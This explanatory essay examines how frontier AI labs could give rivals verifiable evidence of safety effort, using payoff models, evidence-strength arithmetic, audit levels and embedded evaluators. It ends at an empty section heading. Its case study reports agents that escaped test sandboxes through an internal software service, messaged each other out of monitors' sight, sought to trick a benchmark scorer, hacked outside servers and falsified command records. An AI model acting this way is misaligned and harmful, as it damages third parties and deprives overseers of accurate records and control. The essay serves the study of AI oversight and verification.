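# How an AI lab could prove to its rivals that it has not cut safety corners

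## What would a rival lab need to be convinced of?

A frontier AI lab trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese developers are not far behind. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, mostly by releasing more capable models sooner. During 2026, their leaders have said more and more often that they would take greater care if they could trust their competitors to do the same. It is still unclear what evidence could justify that trust. A lab would need to convince the other frontier developers, at home or abroad, whose own caution depends on what they believe about that lab.

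### What safety work is, and what it costs

Safety effort is the work, staff, time and computing power that a lab puts into making and keeping its systems safe, and the speed it gives up to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives examples. Anthropic runs automatic filters (classifiers) meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Its staff attack those filters (red-teaming), and it pays outsiders who find a way through. It guards the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. It also plans to log all its critical AI-development work centrally and have AI search the logs for security threats and for misconduct by people or models.

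Some safety effort consists of restraint. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by 59 authors from OpenAI and some thirty other institutions, uses a definition of responsible development that includes a willingness to delay a release until the developer has established that it is safe for the public, and to abandon projects that fall short.

These precautions take time that a competitor could use. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, and said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the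 incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also publishes safety documents, called system cards, with each model. They often run to hundreds of pages, and in a passage that the blogger Lockwood reproduces, Amodei wrote that the effort could have gone into "maximal commercial advantage".

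It is harder to say how much market position a careful lab loses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, and the same essay also describes a benefit. Recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and the companies they turned down hear why and adopt the practice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. So care does not ruin a lab. But a lab that drops safety work immediately gets back the staff and weeks the work would have taken, so it is tempted to cut corners. Cutting corners here means skipping, shortening or overriding safety work that the lab said it would do or that its own risk assessment calls for.

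### The question in 2020 and in 2026

In a 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues asked whether an AI developer can verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles by then, but outsiders had little means of checking whether anyone followed them. The report also considered a user who might want to check a privacy promise, a regulator who might want to trace the cause of an accident, and an academic who might want to study large systems without industry's computers.

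"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that developers make verifiable claims, which are precise enough to be proven false and can be judged more or less likely on the evidence. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to qualify. A promise to work with qualified third parties to assess the risks of publishing a system comes closer. The paper recommends ten mechanisms, from third-party audits to precise measurement of computing power, and warns that developers may trade safety for a competitive edge where nobody can check their claims. OpenAI's summary of the paper says this ambiguity "could fuel competitive corner-cutting".

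Six years later, employees of the labs described the problem more urgently in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July. It had 1,171 employee signatures at one early count and 1,324 at the count that Willison (2026) quoted a few days later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they neither asked for a slowdown now nor promised one themselves. Although the statement is about speed and the 2020 report was about good practice, the two subjects are connected because speed is the largest thing a lab has to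 give up to be careful.

Anthropic has made some of its safety commitments depend on what rival labs do. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, the company did not lower any safeguard already in place, though it turned some planned ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The current policy also contains commitments that apply only where Anthropic "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". In June the company wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", in a passage reproduced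 on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). How confident would Anthropic need to be that its rivals were doing the same?

### Two labs and a threshold

In a simple numerical example, two labs each choose between care and corner-cutting, without seeing what the other chooses. In each cell, the first figure is how good the outcome is for Lab A and the second is how good it is for Lab B, counting each lab's revenue, market position and share of the danger.

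| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both labs are careful, they get 4 each. If both cut corners, they get 2 each, because neither gains a lead and the world is more dangerous. If only one is careful, it gets 0, because it bears the burden of its precautions, loses the lead and is still exposed to the other lab's unsafe system. The lab that cuts corners gets 3, because the added risk offsets part of the value of its lead. Anthropic described the careful lab's position in June 2026, when it wrote that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is", as Dawn reported.

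Let *p* be the probability, in Lab A's eyes, that Lab B is careful. Then Lab A can expect

- from care: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from cutting corners: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Care pays when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is above 2/3.

The two labs here are in what game theorists call an assurance game. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 4 by being careful too and 3 by cutting corners, so neither wants to exploit a careful rival. But if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is careful, both will cut corners and get 2. Doubt about the other lab is the only reason they cut corners, so evidence alone can fix the problem.

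The threshold depends on the payoffs. If customers and recruits reward a lab for being the only careful one, as Amodei believes they do, and this raises its payoff from 0 to 1, being careful is the better choice once *p* passes 1/2. Having more rivals makes the threshold harder to reach if a single corner-cutter is enough to spoil the outcome. If a lab has four rivals and each is independently careful with a probability of 90%, the chance that all four are careful is about 66%, just below the original threshold.

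If the lone cutter's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay the same, cutting corners is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability. Even with perfect proof that Lab B is careful, Lab A does better by cutting corners, 5 against 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation, and no audit of Lab B can resolve it. Somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on the lone cutter restores the first table, with its threshold of 2/3. Penalties also depend on evidence, so if cheats are caught only half the time, the penalty has to be 4.

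*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a fuller version of the race. In its model, safe play costs more and is slower, while unsafe play risks a disaster that wipes out the reckless player's winnings. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the paper's formulas imply that when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the players would do better if all were safe, but competition drives them to be unsafe. Below 33%, racing is better even for the group in the model, but the model counts only the racers' own gains and losses, and including harm to bystanders would lower that threshold. The paper then lets players commit to safety in advance and punishes those who break their commitment by slowing them down, which markedly improves safety in the range where competition would otherwise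 make players unsafe. The sanctions limit the strategy of signing the commitment and then cheating because the other side can see who cheated, which real labs cannot count on.

Labs' statements of willingness are weak evidence of whether a lab that cuts corners alone today would get a payoff of 3 or 5. Altman told reporters that pacing is "in everyone's interest", and Anthropic's June wording points the same way. Both statements fit a payoff of 3, but a lab that stood to get 5 would have every reason to say the same, since it gains most when its rivals are careful. It would therefore be rash to rely on evidence alone, without penalties. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the capacity to verify claims would be insufficient on its own and that oversight bodies must also align developers' incentives with the public interest.

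### How strong the evidence has to be

Where evidence can convince a rival, the threshold also determines how much evidence the rival needs. Brundage and colleagues drew on a definition of trust by the sociologist Diego Gambetta that closely fits the example. Under this definition, trusting people means thinking they are likely enough to act well that cooperating with them is worth considering. In the example, "likely enough" means a probability of 2/3.

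The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier a careful lab is than a careless one to produce it. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and it works on odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

A rival that starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 that the lab is careful. To reach 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, it needs evidence at least twice as likely to come from a careful lab as from a careless one. (At exactly twice, the rival does equally well by taking care or cutting corners.) A more suspicious rival needs much stronger evidence. If it starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the evidence must be at least 8 times as likely to come from a careful lab; if it starts at 10%, at least 18 times.

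Suppose 90% of careful labs would pass an audit. If 60% of careless labs would also pass, the audit's strength is 1.5, and a pass raises the rival's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 60%, which doesn't change what the rival should do. If only 30% of careless labs would pass, the strength is 3 and the rival's confidence rises to 75%. The audit is stronger in the second case only because fewer careless labs would pass it. A safety policy that every lab publishes, careful or not, has a strength of 1 and shouldn't change any rival's confidence.

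Two independent audits of strength 1.5 have a combined strength of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is enough to pass the threshold. If the same trick fools both, the second audit adds nothing. Refusing an audit is also evidence. Suppose one in ten careful labs would refuse, compared with four in ten careless labs. A refusal then has a strength of 1/4, which lowers the rival's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 20%.

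Nobody can measure these rates for real labs, because there is no group of labs known to be careless on which to test an audit. An outsider can instead ask how easily a careless lab could have produced the same audit result, safety document or staffing figure. The harder and more expensive that would be, the stronger the evidence. This is also why a promise may be more persuasive if a lab has to give something up to make it.

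### Rivals, regulators and the public

The same document can be strong evidence for one audience and irrelevant to another, because they are deciding different things. Users want to know whether a product keeps its promises. The wider public also has a question about power, which Karpf bluntly framed as whether the AI industry should be permitted to regulate itself at all. A lab could prove its diligence beyond doubt without answering that question.

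Lawmakers mostly want to know about results. The lead lawmakers behind three American state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) after reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. They worried about whether researchers can reliably keep models from going rogue, and what would happen to the public if they can't. A regulator can set a standard and check whether the system meets it, and may be content with a lab that met it cheaply. It can also demand documents to get evidence and impose fines to change a lab's incentives.

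A rival has no such powers, and its question is harder to answer. It wants to know whether the lab is now spending the time and money that care requires, in work that no outsider sees, and whether it will keep doing so. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay by Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report, comes close to specifying what would convince a rival. It argues that outsiders should have high confidence that a developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident or through lax security. They should also be confident that its statements about risks, safeguards and uses are complete as well as accurate, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. If those plans changed, there should be visible signs early enough for others to act. Brundage expected developers afraid of being outcompeted to cut more corners without such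 signals, and argued that playing safe is easier "when you know others are doing so".

Completeness and early warning matter most to a rival. An accurate report on one released model doesn't rule out carelessness in the lab's other projects, and a rival that learns of cheating a year late learns too late to avoid the loss. Brundage granted that the proof is hard to give because the information it requires may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses, but pointed to nuclear arms control, where adversaries agreed to inspections inside each other's weapons facilities. Brundage also judged that no pre-release model testing had yet come near the required standard. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed something closer to those inspections, in which outside evaluators would have continuing, employee-like access to a lab and would check the training process as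 well as the finished model.

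## Why is safety effort harder to verify than capability?

To prove its model can do something, a lab only has to let somebody watch the model do it. Suppose the lab says its model can find unknown flaws in software. If a sceptic picks a program the lab has never seen and the model finds such a flaw in it, this proves the claim, regardless of how many earlier attempts failed or who paid for the test. Rivals can often run such tests themselves, because they can buy access to most released models.

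Safety effort is harder to verify than capability because rivals want to know that a lab skipped nothing important. The lab can show that it did a particular piece of work, such as attacking its own filters, but that is little evidence about the rest. Its rivals would need a complete list of the work the lab should have done and evidence about every item on it.

Suppose a lab runs 200 internal tests in three months and switches off monitoring in ten of them. An auditor who picks 20 tests at random and checks each one perfectly still has a 34% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the lab picks the 20, it can make sure the auditor finds nothing. And if the lab leaves the ten unmonitored tests off the list, the auditor can check every test on it and still miss them.

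A lab's claim that its model lacks a capability is just as hard to verify. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it too little computing time or poor tools, because it held back on purpose, or because the task was broken. OpenAI was testing its agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when they escaped in July 2026. Their main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Broken tasks may explain some of those failures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. It also reports that agents working together reached milestones that a single agent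 of similar ability probably could not have reached, so a lab that tested its agents one at a time would have underestimated what a thousand of them could do.

Both difficulties come from having to prove an absence. A lab nearly always has to do this to show that it has been careful, but rarely to show what its model can do.

### What an outsider can see

An outsider can look for signs of care in a lab's inputs (staff, computing power and time), processes (the tests it runs and how it responds to objections), outputs (papers and safeguards) and outcomes (whether incidents happen).

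| | What an outsider can see | How a careless lab could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Job adverts, public staff profiles, announced delays; computing power only if the lab gives figures | Relabel product work as safety work; hire safety staff and ignore them; call a late product a cautious one |
| **Processes** | Published test results; accounts from outside evaluators and former staff | Choose easy tests; leave awkward ones off the list; record an objection and carry on |
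| **Outputs** | Papers, policies and the safeguards on released products, which anyone can try to break | Publish what looks impressive; protect the product but not the systems used inside the lab |
| **Outcomes** | Incidents that become public | Keep incidents quiet, or simply be lucky |

A clean record is weak evidence that a lab is careful, even though outcomes are what everyone ultimately cares about. Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of a visible incident each year and a careless lab has a 10% chance. The careful lab is then 98/90, or about 1.09, times as likely as the careless one to have a year without an incident. Eight clean years in a row have a combined strength of just under 2, the level that would persuade the undecided rival in the earlier example. An incident is much stronger evidence, but it comes only after the harm has occurred. It has a strength of 1/5 and would cut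 the rival's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 17%.

Inputs are visible earlier, but a lab can spend a large safety budget badly. Outputs are the easiest to inspect, so a lab has a reason to put its best work there. Processes come closest to what a rival wants to know, but they mostly happen where a rival can't see them.

### Is the work any good?

A rival that saw all of a lab's safety work would still have to judge it. Economists have studied a similar problem in car repair and medicine. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after paying. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

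Safety work is unusually hard to judge, even after the fact. If a lab spends six months testing a model and nothing goes wrong afterwards, the testing may have prevented a disaster, or the model may have been harmless all along. A rival that misjudges this work is harmed much as a customer would be, because it relies on that judgement when it slows its own development. Customers in ordinary markets have some protection if they can check what work the seller did, or if the seller is liable for bad work. Liability is less useful against a catastrophe that could cost more than the lab is worth.

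*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested, in a narrow setting, whether experts can tell good safety research from bad. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote research proposals, and experienced AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, argued about their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, barely above chance. After discussion, and counting only the judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, it rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of those pairs, and almost all the other models were close to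 chance. If AI reviewers agreed with researchers more often, they would be a cheap way to read a rival's safety work in bulk.

The 53% agreement rate can be converted into a strength, as defined earlier, if one proposal in each pair really is better and the experts make their mistakes independently. Each expert is then right about 62% of the time, so a verdict from one of them has a strength of about 1.6, too weak to move an undecided rival past the threshold.

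I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

The researchers were judging short proposals, and finished research may be easier to assess because it comes with results. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and a rival's experts could take longer. But nobody in the study was trying to make weak work look strong, as a careless lab would.

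If rivals judge a lab only by what they can measure, the lab may neglect the safety work they can't. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this danger, which economists call the multitask problem, in a 1991 paper. When a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured duties pull effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they have less reason to teach anything the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better with a flat wage.

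A lab that earns trust by publishing safety papers has a reason to move people from internal monitoring to writing papers. This raises trust in the lab but may make its systems less safe. Publications also become weaker evidence of safety effort over time, because careless labs learn what to publish.

### When knowing more makes things worse

Since capability is easier to verify, labs might start by being open about that. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a reason for caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which chance determines, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

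score = capability − safety level

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so more care makes a team's win safer but less likely. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

Take two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1), whose capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 4. Solving the model gives these risks:

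| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% |
| Its own capability | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 23% |

When each team knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it by taking less care. Teams that don't know how close the race is lack this reason to cut safety so far.

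In this model, openness about capability can raise the risk in a hostile race, but it doesn't always. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risk is 50% when teams know neither team's capability and 67% when each knows its own, and it stays at 67% when each also knows its rival's. If enmity then falls to 0.5, learning the rival's capability reduces the risk from 56% to 42%.

Openness about safety effort may not backfire if teams can react to what they see. In the model, they choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other. If two teams are equally capable and have full enmity, neither has a lead that would let it take precautions and still win, so both choose zero safety, disaster is certain and both get 0. If each could instead see the other's safety level and match any cut before the race ends, both could stay at full safety, because cutting corners would gain nothing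 once the other team did the same. Each would then win half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5.

This works only if the evidence arrives before the race ends, because a team that can hide a small safety cut until then wins almost every time. Rivals can also learn from evidence of care how much speed the careful lab has given up, and one bent on winning could use that to overtake it.

### The Hugging Face incident

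The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this because OpenAI and outside investigators have since published a lot about what happened inside the lab.

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep each agent away from the internet and from other agents. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and they found they could also use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They were mostly looking for clues about how to trick the benchmark's automatic scorer.

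On 11 July the agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually reached 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

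Signs had been appearing for weeks. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, and Sabin reported that the on-call staff decided not to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity took Artifactory down. The security team rebuilt it and the hacking tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI wrote that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

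The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing (syndicated in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised that it needed to improve faster (凤凰网, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 2026).

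The evidence that OpenAI rushed and monitored poorly is stronger than the evidence that it broke a promise. The Times story describes executives who hurried tests despite a warning about monitoring, but it does not describe a test that OpenAI had promised and then dropped. OpenAI says it weakened the safeguards to find out what the models could do. That explains why it switched off some protections, but not why nobody was watching the agents' reasoning.

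The outside investigation could not settle the question either. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified the records of commands, apparently as small experiments.

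Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation worked, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The report is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour but weak evidence about OpenAI's diligence, which a rival would most want to know about.

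### What would have warned a rival?

In June 2026, OpenAI's rivals would have seen no public sign of the coming attack. The safeguards on its released products worked fairly well. When OpenAI later tested the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, its tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company had also invested heavily in automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and these covered many of its largest training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used. Even an accurate figure for its spending on monitoring would have reassured rivals when they should have been worried.

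The problem was that the monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A complete register of internal tests, listing for each one the model, the safeguards in force and the reason for any exemption, could have exposed this gap before the tests began. Someone would have had to make sure the register was complete, which is one argument for the evaluators with employee-like access that Amodei proposed.

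The incident log would also have been useful if a rival could have learned its contents. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Amodei has also written that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

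If careful labs also catch their agents misbehaving, a sighting like the one in late May is weak evidence of carelessness. The lab's response is stronger evidence. Suppose two in ten careful labs and six in ten careless ones would let a test continue after an alert like the one on 27 June. The decision to continue then has a strength of 1/3, and lowers a rival's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 25%.

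OpenAI's promises after the attack would have been a poor substitute for such records. In August it announced stricter isolation and wider monitoring. In September it disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access nobody had noticed at the time, as 凤凰网 reported.

The employees' emails were probably the clearest warning, and the hardest for a rival to obtain. Events in October made it even harder to know whether such objections are considered. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact, and he said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with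 METR. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so a rival can't tell whether it punished people for raising concerns or for breaking an ordinary company rule.

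## What can outside evaluators working inside a lab establish?

An evaluator working inside OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked which hacking tests were running and whether the monitors covered them. Most outside evaluators have less access. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release through the interface that customers' software uses, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Evaluators with this kind of access can observe what a model does in a test, but they can't tell which tests the lab left unmonitored.

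### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes what a thorough inspection of a lab would involve. Three of its many authors work at METR. The paper defines an audit as using deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social harms such as addiction.

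An audit should cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a chat product is well protected and conclude that the lab is careful, even though the lab runs the same model internally with its safeguards off. Auditors should therefore also examine how the company uses AI internally, how it secures its information and how it makes safety decisions.

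The paper grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor takes on trust.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the auditor assesses risks across the company.
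- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and a fuller view of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Auditors need more access at higher levels, which can include the inner workings of models, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

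The lab in the earlier example leaves its ten unmonitored tests off the list. If the auditor relies on that list, this lab passes as easily as an honest one, so a pass has a strength of about 1 on this point. An auditor with AAL-2 access could compare the list with records of computing use, or ask staff what they ran last month, and would catch some of the labs that cheat. The audit would have to reach AAL-4 before a rival could treat a clean result as near proof that the lab had hidden nothing.

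Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues wrote that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so each finding should lapse when its assumptions stop holding. They want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after serious incidents and continuous automatic checks.

### The terms at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators regardless of what other labs did, and called on governments to require other labs to do the same. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. Amodei described this as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

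Six days later Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would also evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. There were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Anthropic next described the METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The team's six members work on company hardware at desks in Anthropic's offices and can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

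Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it kept a redaction right, the contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's published report. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes this right as covering certain sensitive findings.

Three METR publications from the autumn of 2026 show how much such terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is short and covers part of Anthropic's August risk report. The others are the Mythos 5.2 evaluation and a long assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

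| | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk report review, 20 October** | The internal version of the risk report | Veto publication or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| **Research speed assessment, 5 November** | Scores of unreleased models, training and staffing data, interviews | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
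| **Mythos 5.2 evaluation, 9 November** | The model through its interface, and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text |

A veto weakens a review even if the company never uses it. If a careless lab can suppress bad reviews, readers will see only good ones, from careful and careless labs alike. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's future work to be done under different terms.

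### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR began the assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's commitment, and finished on 29 October, two weeks after Anthropic announced the employee-like access. It is therefore a fair test of what outsiders can learn inside a lab, but only a partial test of the new terms.

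METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also reviewed informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji.

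*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected but could decline individual requests. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try the models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how quickly the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

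After October 2025 the scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are. METR divides the recent rate by the earlier one, so the ratio would also look too high if Anthropic had been unusually slow before late 2025.

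Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it extends to messier work. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

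METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The interviews gave some support to both AI and other causes. One researcher used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

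In the Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments will produce nothing useful. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

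Access made a difference to two of these results. An outsider with only the released models would have found it harder to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. The newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely.

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The discrepancy is small, but a rival that wants public statements to be complete as well as accurate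 needs someone to look for discrepancies like this.

### What Anthropic removed

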